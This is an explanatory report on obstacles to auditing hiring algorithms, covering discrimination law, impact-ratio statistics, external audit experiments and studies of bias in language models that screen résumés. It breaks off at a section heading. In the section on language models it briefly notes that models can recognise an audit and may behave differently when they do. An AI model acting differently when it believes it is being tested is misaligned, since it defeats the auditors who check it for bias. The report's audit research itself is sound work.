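# Obstacles to auditing hiring algorithms for discrimination

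## What a hiring audit measures and what stands in its way

Hiring algorithms, or hiring tools, are programs that rank, score, filter or recommend job applicants, or that decide who sees a job advert. An audit tests whether a tool treats people worse because of race, sex, age or another legally protected trait, or screens out one group more than another without good reason. Employers, regulators, journalists, academics and vendors (the companies that make and sell the tools) all carry out audits. How much they can find out depends mostly on their access. Auditors who work with the company may have inside access, meaning access to the model, its code, its training data or the employer's applicant records. Those who run an outside audit, without the company's cooperation, have at best black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs.

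The main US law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, covers age discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces Title VII against private employers, and applicants can also sue.

### Where software acts on applicants

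An applicant may meet several pieces of software before any person reads the application. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez (2020), a law professor and a philosopher at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, describe these stages in *Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral*. They cite a 2018 count in which 98% of Fortune 500 companies used an applicant tracking system, software that collects, sorts and scores applications. The products they name were current in 2020, but the stages are still a useful guide.

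Hiring starts with the advert. An employer pays a platform such as Google or Facebook to show a vacancy, and the platform's algorithm chooses who sees it. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez describe an experiment in which Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought three job adverts on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. The advert for timber work reached an audience that was 90% male, and the one for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female. An employer in that position has excluded nobody by sex and may never learn that the platform showed the advert mostly to one sex.

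Recruiters also search résumé databases such as Indeed and Monster, where a search engine ranks the candidates, and someone who ranks far down the list is unlikely to get a call. Employers then screen résumés using text readers that look for keywords the employer chose, and machine-learning models that score each application by its similarity to the résumés of people who did well or badly in similar jobs. Some employers then use a scored interview, in which a chatbot asks the questions or a program rates a recorded video. In 2020 the vendor HireVue analysed speech patterns and facial expressions in such videos, along with the results of tests resembling video games.

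Different parties hold the evidence an audit needs. The vendor has the model and usually the training data. The employer has records of who applied, what score each person got and who went forward. The advert platform has the log of who saw which advert. Rejected applicants know the outcome but often not their score or the reason, and people who never saw the advert don't have even that. So employers can often compute a tool's selection rates but not inspect how it works, and vendors, who can inspect it, don't know whom their clients hired.

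### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law separates two kinds of discrimination that require different evidence. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez say it requires both different treatment of people in similar positions and an intention to discriminate. Code that subtracts points from women's scores would be a clear example. Real cases are rarely this clear, because a model that learns from past hiring decisions can score women lower even if nobody who built it intended that.

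Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral screens out one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and a passing score on a standardised test. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez report that 34% of the state's white residents had the diploma, compared with 12% of its Black residents, and that 58% of white people passed the test, compared with 6% of Black people. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement had a significant connection with doing the job well.

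Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now runs in three steps. Because the statute fixes them, even opponents of the doctrine set them out in much the same way, as in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that seeks to narrow it:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
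2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

An auditor with the employer's records can do much of the first step, but linking a disparity to a particular practice can be difficult. If a recruiter looks at the scores and then rejects people on other grounds, the final hiring rates mix the tool's effect with the recruiter's, and the auditor needs the tool's own output to separate them. The second step requires evidence that the score predicts job performance. If that evidence exists, the vendor or the employer has it. Proposing an alternative at the third step usually requires changing the model and running it again on the same applicants.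 An audit that reports only a gap in selection rates therefore covers only the first step and does not by itself establish a violation.

### One set of numbers, two tests

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool on applications from 400 men and 300 women. The tool advances 120 of the men (30%) and 66 of the women (22%). The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, here 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8, like this one, is a sign of disparate impact.

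The other usual check is a significance test. It gives the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the tool really advanced men and women at the same rate. Overall, 186 of the 700 advance, a rate of 0.266, and the test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/400 + 1/300)) = 0.08 / 0.0337 ≈ 2.4

By convention a z above 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, only about one time in twenty. At 2.4 the figure is below one in fifty. ("Chance" needs some care here. Many tools give the same résumé the same score every time, so the luck lies in who happened to apply.)

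Halving every count leaves the rates and their ratio unchanged but lowers z to about 1.7, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The ratio test still flags the tool, but the significance test does not. With a very large pool, the significance test can flag a tool that the ratio test passes, as in the last row.

| Applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio | z |
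|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| 350 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 33 of 150 (22%) | 0.73 | 1.7 |
| 70,000 | 12,000 of 40,000 (30%) | 8,100 of 30,000 (27%) | 0.90 | 8.7 |

The ratio measures the size of the gap, and z measures how confidently one can rule out luck, so neither can replace the other. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez note that the law leaves unclear how large a difference must be to count as significant. A range for the ratio is more informative than either number. For the 700 applicants, a standard 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.95. For the 350, it runs from about 0.51 to 1.06, which includes 1, the ratio at which there is no gap. Even with the larger sample, the tool's long-run ratio could be above or below 0.8.

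An auditor's other choices can also change the result, even if the tool stays the same. Comparing the shares of applicants who do not advance (70% of men, 78% of women) gives a ratio of 0.90, which looks harmless, while comparing the shares who do advance (30% and 22%) gives 0.73. The result also depends on which stages the audit covers. Two successive filters with impact ratios of 0.85 would each pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.72, which fails. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez cite work by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues for the general point that a system made of fair components may not be fair. A ratio based only on applications also leaves out people who never saw the advert. To interpret a published audit, readers need to know the counts behind the ratio, the outcome the auditor counted and the stage at which the counting began.

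### Individual and group fairness

Impact ratios measure group fairness, which requires a tool to treat demographic groups equally on average. Individual fairness instead requires that people who are similar in the respects the tool evaluates have similar chances of each outcome.

A tool can meet one demand and fail the other. Suppose the tool in the example advances everyone with at least five years of unbroken experience, which 30% of the men and 22% of the women have. Any two applicants with the same record get the same result, so the tool is individually fair on that measure of similarity, but its impact ratio is still 0.73. Suppose another tool advances the most experienced 30% of the men and a random 30% of the women. Its impact ratio is 1, but a woman with ten years' experience can lose her place to a woman with none, and her chances differ from those of a man with the same record.

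Much of the argument over individual fairness is about who counts as "similar". Two people may each have worked for ten years, but one took a year off in the middle to look after a child. Whether they are similar depends on whether unbroken experience matters for the job, which the definition of individual fairness cannot settle. The employer faces a closely related question at the business-necessity step.

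The same hiring system can accurately be described as having slight or significant bias, depending on whether an audit compares similarly qualified candidates or men and women as groups. In a 2018 study summarised by Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez, Le Chen and colleagues examined the résumé search engines of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, using searches for 35 jobs in 20 American cities and data on 855,000 candidates. They found only a slight bias by sex among candidates with similar qualifications, but a significant one when they compared how men and women as groups fared in the rankings. For 12 of the 35 jobs, the rankings consistently favoured men.

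Individual and group fairness correspond loosely to the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. An auditor can test individual fairness by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which comes close to testing for disparate treatment. Comparing the selection rates of groups in a real applicant pool tests group fairness and comes close to testing for disparate impact. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that an algorithm would pass the other.

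### Five obstacles

Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez list five obstacles to research on algorithmic discrimination. These obstacles block different parts of an audit, and working around one often leaves the others in place.

Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez list trade secrecy as the first obstacle. Vendors treat the structure of the model and the criteria for choosing training data as business secrets, and privacy law protects the résumés in the training set. Without this information, an auditor who has the model's outputs can still measure a gap between groups, but can't tell whether it came from a deliberate choice, the unconscious prejudice of whoever labelled the résumés, or a workplace that already discriminated. They think the last is the most likely. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing the evidence on job-relatedness and from testing an alternative model.

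Even if the vendor hands everything over, many machine-learning models remain black boxes, because nobody, including the vendor, can fully explain how they produced a particular score. Auditors can still measure disparities, but they can explain them only post hoc, by observing how outputs vary with inputs. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez warned in 2020 that such explanations ran a high risk of being spurious.

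Their third obstacle is the proxy input, a feature that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. Postcodes and taste in music can both reveal a good deal about race. A developer who wanted to discriminate could leave race out of the data and use postcodes instead, and the evidence would look the same as if the developer had made an innocent mistake. Proxy inputs mainly prevent applicants from proving intent, which blocks many claims of disparate treatment. They offer much less protection against claims of disparate impact, where the applicant need not show why the gap arose as long as the tool caused it.

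The obstacles described so far affect people who want to study the model from within, but legal limits also restrict research that observes its behaviour from outside. Job sites' terms of use forbid fictitious profiles (test accounts) and automated collection of their pages (scraping). According to Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez, the official reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised computer access, made breaching those terms a possible crime. Courts had begun to weaken that reading by 2020.

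The last obstacle is the conflict between individual and group fairness. Even with full access to the data, an audit may not settle whether a tool is fair, because a vendor and its critics can run correct tests on it and reach opposite conclusions. In some cases, no tool can satisfy both ideals.

To compute an impact ratio, an auditor has to know which applicants are women, Black, or over 40, and résumés seldom include this information. Official figures may also become scarcer, because the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which large employers break down their workforces by race and sex.

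### The federal position in December 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. T. Elliot Gaiser and Joshua Craddock, who signed the opinion, first argue that if unequal outcomes can make an employer liable, the employer will protect itself by choosing people by race until the outcomes look equal. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven had outperformed the others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that doing so was itself unlawful disparate treatment.

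Gaiser and Craddock would keep disparate-impact claims as a device to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, and would reinterpret each of the three steps to fit that purpose. From the first court filing onwards, an applicant would have to allege facts showing that the specific practice caused the gap. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be "presumptively job-related", and only those with no plausible link to the job could create liability. Any alternative would have to serve the employer equally well, including on cost. The Justice Department put the second point more simply in its announcement, saying that employers need only show that a practice "is reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose".

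If courts adopted this reading, outside audits of hiring tools would become much harder. Applicants would need to isolate the software's effect before a lawsuit gave them any right to see the employer's files, when they have little evidence except their rejections. Employers would also have less reason to commission the studies of job-relatedness that an auditor would want to read.

EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials that includes the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarizes their case. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not depend on motive. They say that the majority in *Ricci* had already reconciled the two kinds of claim, and that no other justice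 joined the Scalia opinion the Justice Department relies on. They also object that a standard of "no plausible job-relatedness" would let employers use AI screening that nobody has checked against the needs of the job, and they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on such systems.

Causation by a particular practice and the existence of an alternative are both in the statute, so the dispute over those parts of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is about how much proof to demand. The opinion's presumption that selection procedures are job-related is harder to reconcile with the text. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion on business justification with the applicant, and in 1991 Congress overrode that part of the ruling, as the Office itself recounts. A presumption in the employer's favour would undo much of that change.

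The opinion also leaves two openings for auditors. First, Gaiser and Craddock accept statistics as one piece of evidence from which a court may infer intentional discrimination. This is in tension with Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez's view that patterns in a model's decisions permit no inference about intent. They are right that a pattern alone cannot settle whether discrimination was intentional, but a court can weigh it with other facts. Second, the opinion expressly leaves aside claims under the age statute, which matters for *Mobley v. Workday*, in which older applicants are suing a large vendor of screening software.

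An opinion of this kind does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell notes. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, likewise says in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the opinion cannot make new law or change existing law. But the Justice Department and the EEOC dropped disparate impact from their civil rights enforcement after an executive order in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and state agencies can enforce their own laws.

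The four-fifths rule has less legal force than the statute because it comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence, in a prescribed form, that the procedure measures or predicts job performance. Gaiser and Craddock criticize these requirements as hopelessly detailed, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with work performance and 19 for one showing that a test samples the content of the job.

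The EEOC plans to withdraw the interpretive part of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives the agency's timetable as a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, with the record-keeping duties on a separate, slower track. In the latest reported step, the EEOC sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, online by 20 October. No report of a published final rule had appeared by early December. Readers can check the rule's current status in the *Federal Register* under RIN 3046-AB43.

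The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, but OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own regulations on 31 July. According to the National Law Review analysis, employers would be free of the paperwork but would lose an officially approved method of proving business necessity while still facing liability. Courts have long treated the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive, but it is unclear whether they would continue to do so after a withdrawal. An auditor could still calculate the impact ratio by dividing 22% by 30%, but the 0.8 threshold would rest on custom, earlier court decisions and any state or local rules that adopt it.

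## Testing a hiring system from outside

An auditor with only black-box access can test hiring software in three main ways: by sending in applications that match except for a signal of race, sex or age, by searching for candidates as a recruiter would and recording who ranks where, or by buying job adverts and measuring who sees them. These methods cover different stages of hiring and differ in how well they separate discrimination from differences in qualifications.

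### Matched applications

In a matched-application test, the auditor applies for real jobs with fictitious applications of equal quality. The auditor randomly assigns each application a signal, such as a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and compares how often employers reply. Because the assignment is random, differences in qualifications cannot explain a gap in reply rates that is too large to be luck.

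Economists used this design on human recruiters long before anyone tried it on software. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical résumés with Black-sounding names. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that this evidence is statistical, so it shows that the employers as a group treated the names differently, but not which employers did.

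Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a much larger experiment to find out which. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the Fortune 500 companies. At each company they chose up to 125 vacancies, each in a different county, and sent every vacancy four pairs of applications. Each pair had one applicant with a Black name and one with a white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A high-school graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered the chance of contact by 0.6 points.

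A callback depends on every earlier step, including any software that scored the application and any recruiter who read it. To estimate the software's effect, Kline and colleagues compared employers whose hiring websites ran on different vendors' systems. Callback gaps varied little between systems, so they concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others. The comparison would miss a bias that all the systems shared, and the experiment predates the wide use of language models to read résumés. To isolate a hiring tool's effect, an auditor needs a more direct measure of its output, such as a score that the applicant can see.

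### How many applications a test needs

Suppose employers call back 10% of one group and 8% of another. The usual formula for the number of applications needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two callback rates. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that a real gap of this size has a four-in-five chance of showing up as significant. Here

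n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

and the auditor needs about 6,400 applications in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap. Halving it roughly quadruples the work.

| Callback rates | Gap (points) | Applications per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 5 | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 2 | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 1 | 13,500 |
| 25% and 23% | 2 | 7,200 |

Auditors need fewer applications if they send both members of a pair to the same employer, since this removes the differences between vacancies. Suppose 4% of pairs end in a callback for the white name only and 2% in a callback for the Black name only. About 1,200 pairs are enough to detect this two-point gap. But an employer who receives two similar applications may realize it is a test.

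Even Kline and colleagues had at most 500 applications per group at any one company. By the formula above, a test of that size would reliably detect only gaps of at least seven or eight points, several times the average they found. They therefore used all 108 companies to estimate how widely the gaps varied, and combined that estimate with each company's own results. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) had developed methods of this kind to help decide which employers to investigate. Kline and colleagues flagged 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a cut-off at which they expected only about one false alarm among the 23. So an outside test can identify individual employers, but this one needed tens of thousands of applications.

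### Rankings on candidate-search sites

An auditor with a recruiter's account can study real candidates instead of inventing applicants. The auditor runs searches, saves the results, infers each candidate's sex or race and checks whether one group ranks lower. Le Chen and colleagues did this on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018). They found a slight bias between similar candidates and a significant one between men and women as groups. They recorded each candidate's rank, inferred gender and profile data such as education and experience. They also scored the relevance of each candidate's job title and skills by the share of matching keywords.

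Comparing similar profiles works only if the auditor can see what the site ranks on. If the site also uses how often a candidate answers recruiters, for example, that could explain a gap between men and women whose visible profiles match. Conversely, if employers have been slower to promote women, an auditor who compares only people with the same job title will understate the discrimination.

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested a ranking for which LinkedIn had published a fairness rule. According to LinkedIn's publications, its system retrieves a pool of relevant candidates, then scores them on their fit for the job and their likelihood of replying. As of 2019, it also adjusted the order to keep each group's share of the top results close to its share of the pool. If a group makes up a fraction p of the pool, the first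 k places must include p × k of its members, rounded up or down. For example, if the pool is 40% women, the first 12 places must include four or five women.

Behzad and colleagues ran identical searches on five consecutive days and found minority groups under-represented among the top results of many searches. Some groups' positions also fluctuated more from day to day, so a recruiter who comes back the next day may no longer see the same person.

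These findings do not show that LinkedIn broke its rule. Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that some disparity in the early ranks may be impossible to remove. One reason is that if a group makes up 3% of the pool, the rule allows the first 33 places to include none of its members. The rule also applies only to the retrieved pool, so it would not correct a first stage that left out qualified women. Errors in the inferred group labels also make the findings less certain, and LinkedIn may have changed the system since 2019.

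### Who sees a job advert

An auditor can study adverts as a viewer or as an advertiser. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) studied them as a viewer in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, using a program that simulated 1,000 web users, half with their gender set to female in Google's advert settings and half to male. Each simulated user visited 100 employment websites and then collected the adverts Google placed on the *Times of India* site. Adverts from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. A classifier trained on the adverts of 900 users identified the gender setting of the other 100 with 93% accuracy, which would be extremely unlikely if the setting made no difference.

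That experiment ran in May 2014. Three more ran in July, two of them with small changes, and found no significant difference. In the July run that repeated the original set-up, the coaching adverts appeared only 48 times, all to the male group. The original result therefore depended largely on one advertiser's campaign. Datta and colleagues also could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible, because the adverts a viewer sees don't show whether the advertiser asked to reach men or Google's algorithm selected them.

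In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) removed that uncertainty by buying the adverts themselves. They ran their job adverts on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so competing advertisers affected them all alike. The skewed timber and supermarket adverts described earlier were the extremes among eleven kinds of job, each advertised with five different images. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. The location of each view then indicated the viewer's race.

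They also investigated what caused the skew. They made some images 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Adverts with hidden images that stereotypically appeal to men reached more men than those with hidden images that stereotypically appeal to women. Viewers could not have caused this by reacting to the pictures, so Facebook was very probably classifying the images automatically and using the results to choose the audience. The budget also affected the audience. The same advert reached an audience more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

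A platform could answer that it was only showing each job to the people qualified for it. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested that defence by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are 98% male, and for Instacart, where more than half are female. The others were software engineering at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales at a car dealer and a jeweller. If both adverts in a pair target the same people at the same time, and those people are equally qualified for both jobs, qualifications cannot explain why one advert reaches more women.

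Imana and colleagues ran each pair on three audiences, which gave nine comparisons on each platform. On Facebook, all nine showed a significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one was significant, and barely so. Nine tests of a platform with no skew would produce at least one significant result more than a third of the time.

The LinkedIn experiment shows that any skew there was much smaller than on Facebook, but it cannot rule out a modest one. In one of the driver runs, women made up 49% of the identifiable audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart, a difference with a z of about 1.6. The two samples had 474 and 426 views, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about nine points. LinkedIn had also withheld the location for more than 40% of the views, so the viewers' sex could not be inferred.

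Imana and colleagues also checked whether the advertiser's instructions caused the gaps. They first asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the adverts. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but were still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. The design's main weakness is its assumption that the paired jobs need the same qualifications, which is easier to accept for two driving jobs than for selling cars and selling jewellery. The experiments cost nearly $5,000, and Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500.

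### Language models that read résumés

An auditor can test a language model without vacancies or employers by sending it tens of thousands of matched résumés and asking which applicants to interview, so sample size is rarely the problem. Even so, studies from 2023 and 2024 disagreed about the direction of bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reviews that work and lists some studies that found favouritism towards women and minorities and others that found penalties for minority applicants. One study found both, depending on whether the model was comparing candidates or setting a salary.

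One explanation, offered by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, is that the bias changed direction as developers released new models. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, matched to real job postings, and asked for a yes or no on each candidate. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points (Llama-3.1-8B), though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

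The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct the models after their initial training caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and they included only one model from the older generation. They also say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points they give for the Kline experiment. The experiment's published headline figure is 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's.

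Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found very little evidence of demographic bias. They asked the models to rate candidates from 1 to 5, shortlist or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. They also set similar tasks in lending and medical triage. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after correction for the number of tests. In shortlisting, the average gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was roughly equal to or larger than any demographic effect.

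Vohra and Ravikiran ran into two problems that other auditors can learn from. First, when they put résumés that differed only in name or only in a hobby side by side and allowed ties, the models tied them every time. Because such a test reveals nothing, the researchers had to hide the comparison among résumés of varying quality. Disguising an audit also helps because models can often recognise one and may behave differently when they do. Second, rewording the instructions at first seemed to reverse the effect of race, but the reversal disappeared once the researchers noticed that the Black and white names in that part of the test had been attached to different applications.

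The results of the two 2026 studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found in newer models were about one point or less, and with 24,000 pairs even a small gap can be statistically significant. Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error rules out an average gap of one point across their five models, but not a gap of that size in one of them. Whether a small gap matters in practice depends on how selective the tool is. A three-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.95 if the tool advances 60% of one group and 57% of the other, but 0.70 if it advances 10% and 7%.

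An average can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries of the kind a recruiter or another model might use to choose candidates. Changing the name on a résumé left the facts in the summary largely stable but altered the evaluative language, mainly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so an audit of group averages might miss the effect.

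In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two members of 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, although its net gap was only three points. Some of those answers would probably have differed between two white names as well. An auditor can find out how many by adding pairs whose names signal the same race, and can report how often answers differ within a pair as well as which name they favor.

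### What outside tests miss

Only a test of an employer's configured hiring tool can establish how it treats applicants, though an audit of the underlying model can suggest what to look for. Gao and colleagues tested a general-purpose model with one short prompt, worded the same way for every job. A vendor building a product on that model would add its own instructions and perhaps further training, and the employer would choose the criteria and the pass mark. Any of these could create or remove a gap between groups. For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran say their results do not certify any system in use.

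Names are imperfect signals of race. They also suggest social class, age and whether someone is foreign, so a gap between two sets of names may reflect any of these. The lack of a gap is ambiguous too, because the model may not have associated the names with race. Using many names per group helps, as does adding other signals, such as membership of a student society. But different signals may produce different results, so an audit that uses only names tests only for bias triggered by names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the signal used for the same group.

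Some hiring tools do not work properly with invented people. A ranking based on years of activity on a site has little data on a new test account, and a tool that scores video interviews or checks identities needs a real person. Even if the site accepts the account, it may rank every newcomer near the bottom, which would hide a gap between groups of established users. Recruiting real jobseekers avoids this problem, but the auditor can no longer assign race or sex at random. Test accounts also breach most platforms' policies, as Imana and colleagues note, and that can carry legal risks.

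A more basic limitation is that matched applications remove the differences between applicants that often cause disparate impact. The tool described earlier that requires five years of unbroken experience would pass any test that varies only the names, even though it advances fewer women than men.

Audit results also go out of date. The coaching adverts in Datta and colleagues' experiment had almost disappeared within two months, and in under three years OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to showing no significant gap. A published audit should state when the test took place and which version of the system it covered, because the vendor may since have replaced the model.

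### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. They call for "white-box" access to the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training). They also call for "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

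An AI system has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so queries can prove that a fault exists but can't guarantee that there is none. The findings also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have biases that the test missed, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for only the cases it covers. Outsiders also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter runs after the model has scored an applicant, for instance, they see only the combined result.

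One reply is that discrimination claims depend mainly on outcomes. An applicant can use selection rates to take the first step in a disparate-impact case without knowing how the model works. The mechanism can also matter less than the result in disparate-treatment cases. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer whose decision to contact someone depends on perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, and that courts can infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment. They think it is unclear whether a matched-application test would be enough to win such a case, though it could help to build one or show regulators where to investigate. This kind of evidence has become more useful to federal agencies since they stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules.

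*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as a source of concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It even says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. In hiring, that can be true only if the auditor can query the version the employer uses, with realistic applications. The paper calls black-box access the necessary minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more.

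The argument that a system has too many possible inputs to test is less persuasive for hiring than for some other uses of AI. It is strongest for rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, where one overlooked input can matter more than thousands of harmless ones. A gap in selection rates is an average, so auditors can estimate it from a random sample of applications with a known margin of error. But the sample has to resemble the employer's applicants, and outsiders seldom know who they are.

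Casper and colleagues are right that black-box access is not enough for the later steps of a disparate-impact case, which deal with business necessity and alternatives. But the missing evidence at that point is mostly applicant records, validation studies and training data, which would usually help a discrimination claim more than the model's weights would.

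## Whether scraping and test accounts are crimes in the United States

Most of the outside tests described so far break a website's terms of use, because they rely on test accounts, scraping or both. Breaking a contract normally leads to a civil suit at worst. But for years the federal government read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) so broadly that breaking a website's terms could also be a crime.

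### What the CFAA forbids

The provision that matters to auditors applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) defines a protected computer as any computer connected to the internet. A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain, meant to further another crime or tort, or took information worth more than $5,000. A company can also sue over the same conduct if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Courts apply the same wording in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling in one kind affects the other.

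Congress never defined "authorization". It defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". But it did not specify what determines entitlement, which could be a password or the terms of use.

If violating a website's terms of service is a crime, then an ordinary online test for discrimination is a crime too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of a researcher who registers under a false first name on a job site with a "real name" policy. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's case page for *Sandvig v. Barr*, terms often also forbid creating multiple accounts and even recording publicly visible information. Offline, the federal government itself uses matched testers to look for discrimination.

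### The researchers who sued first

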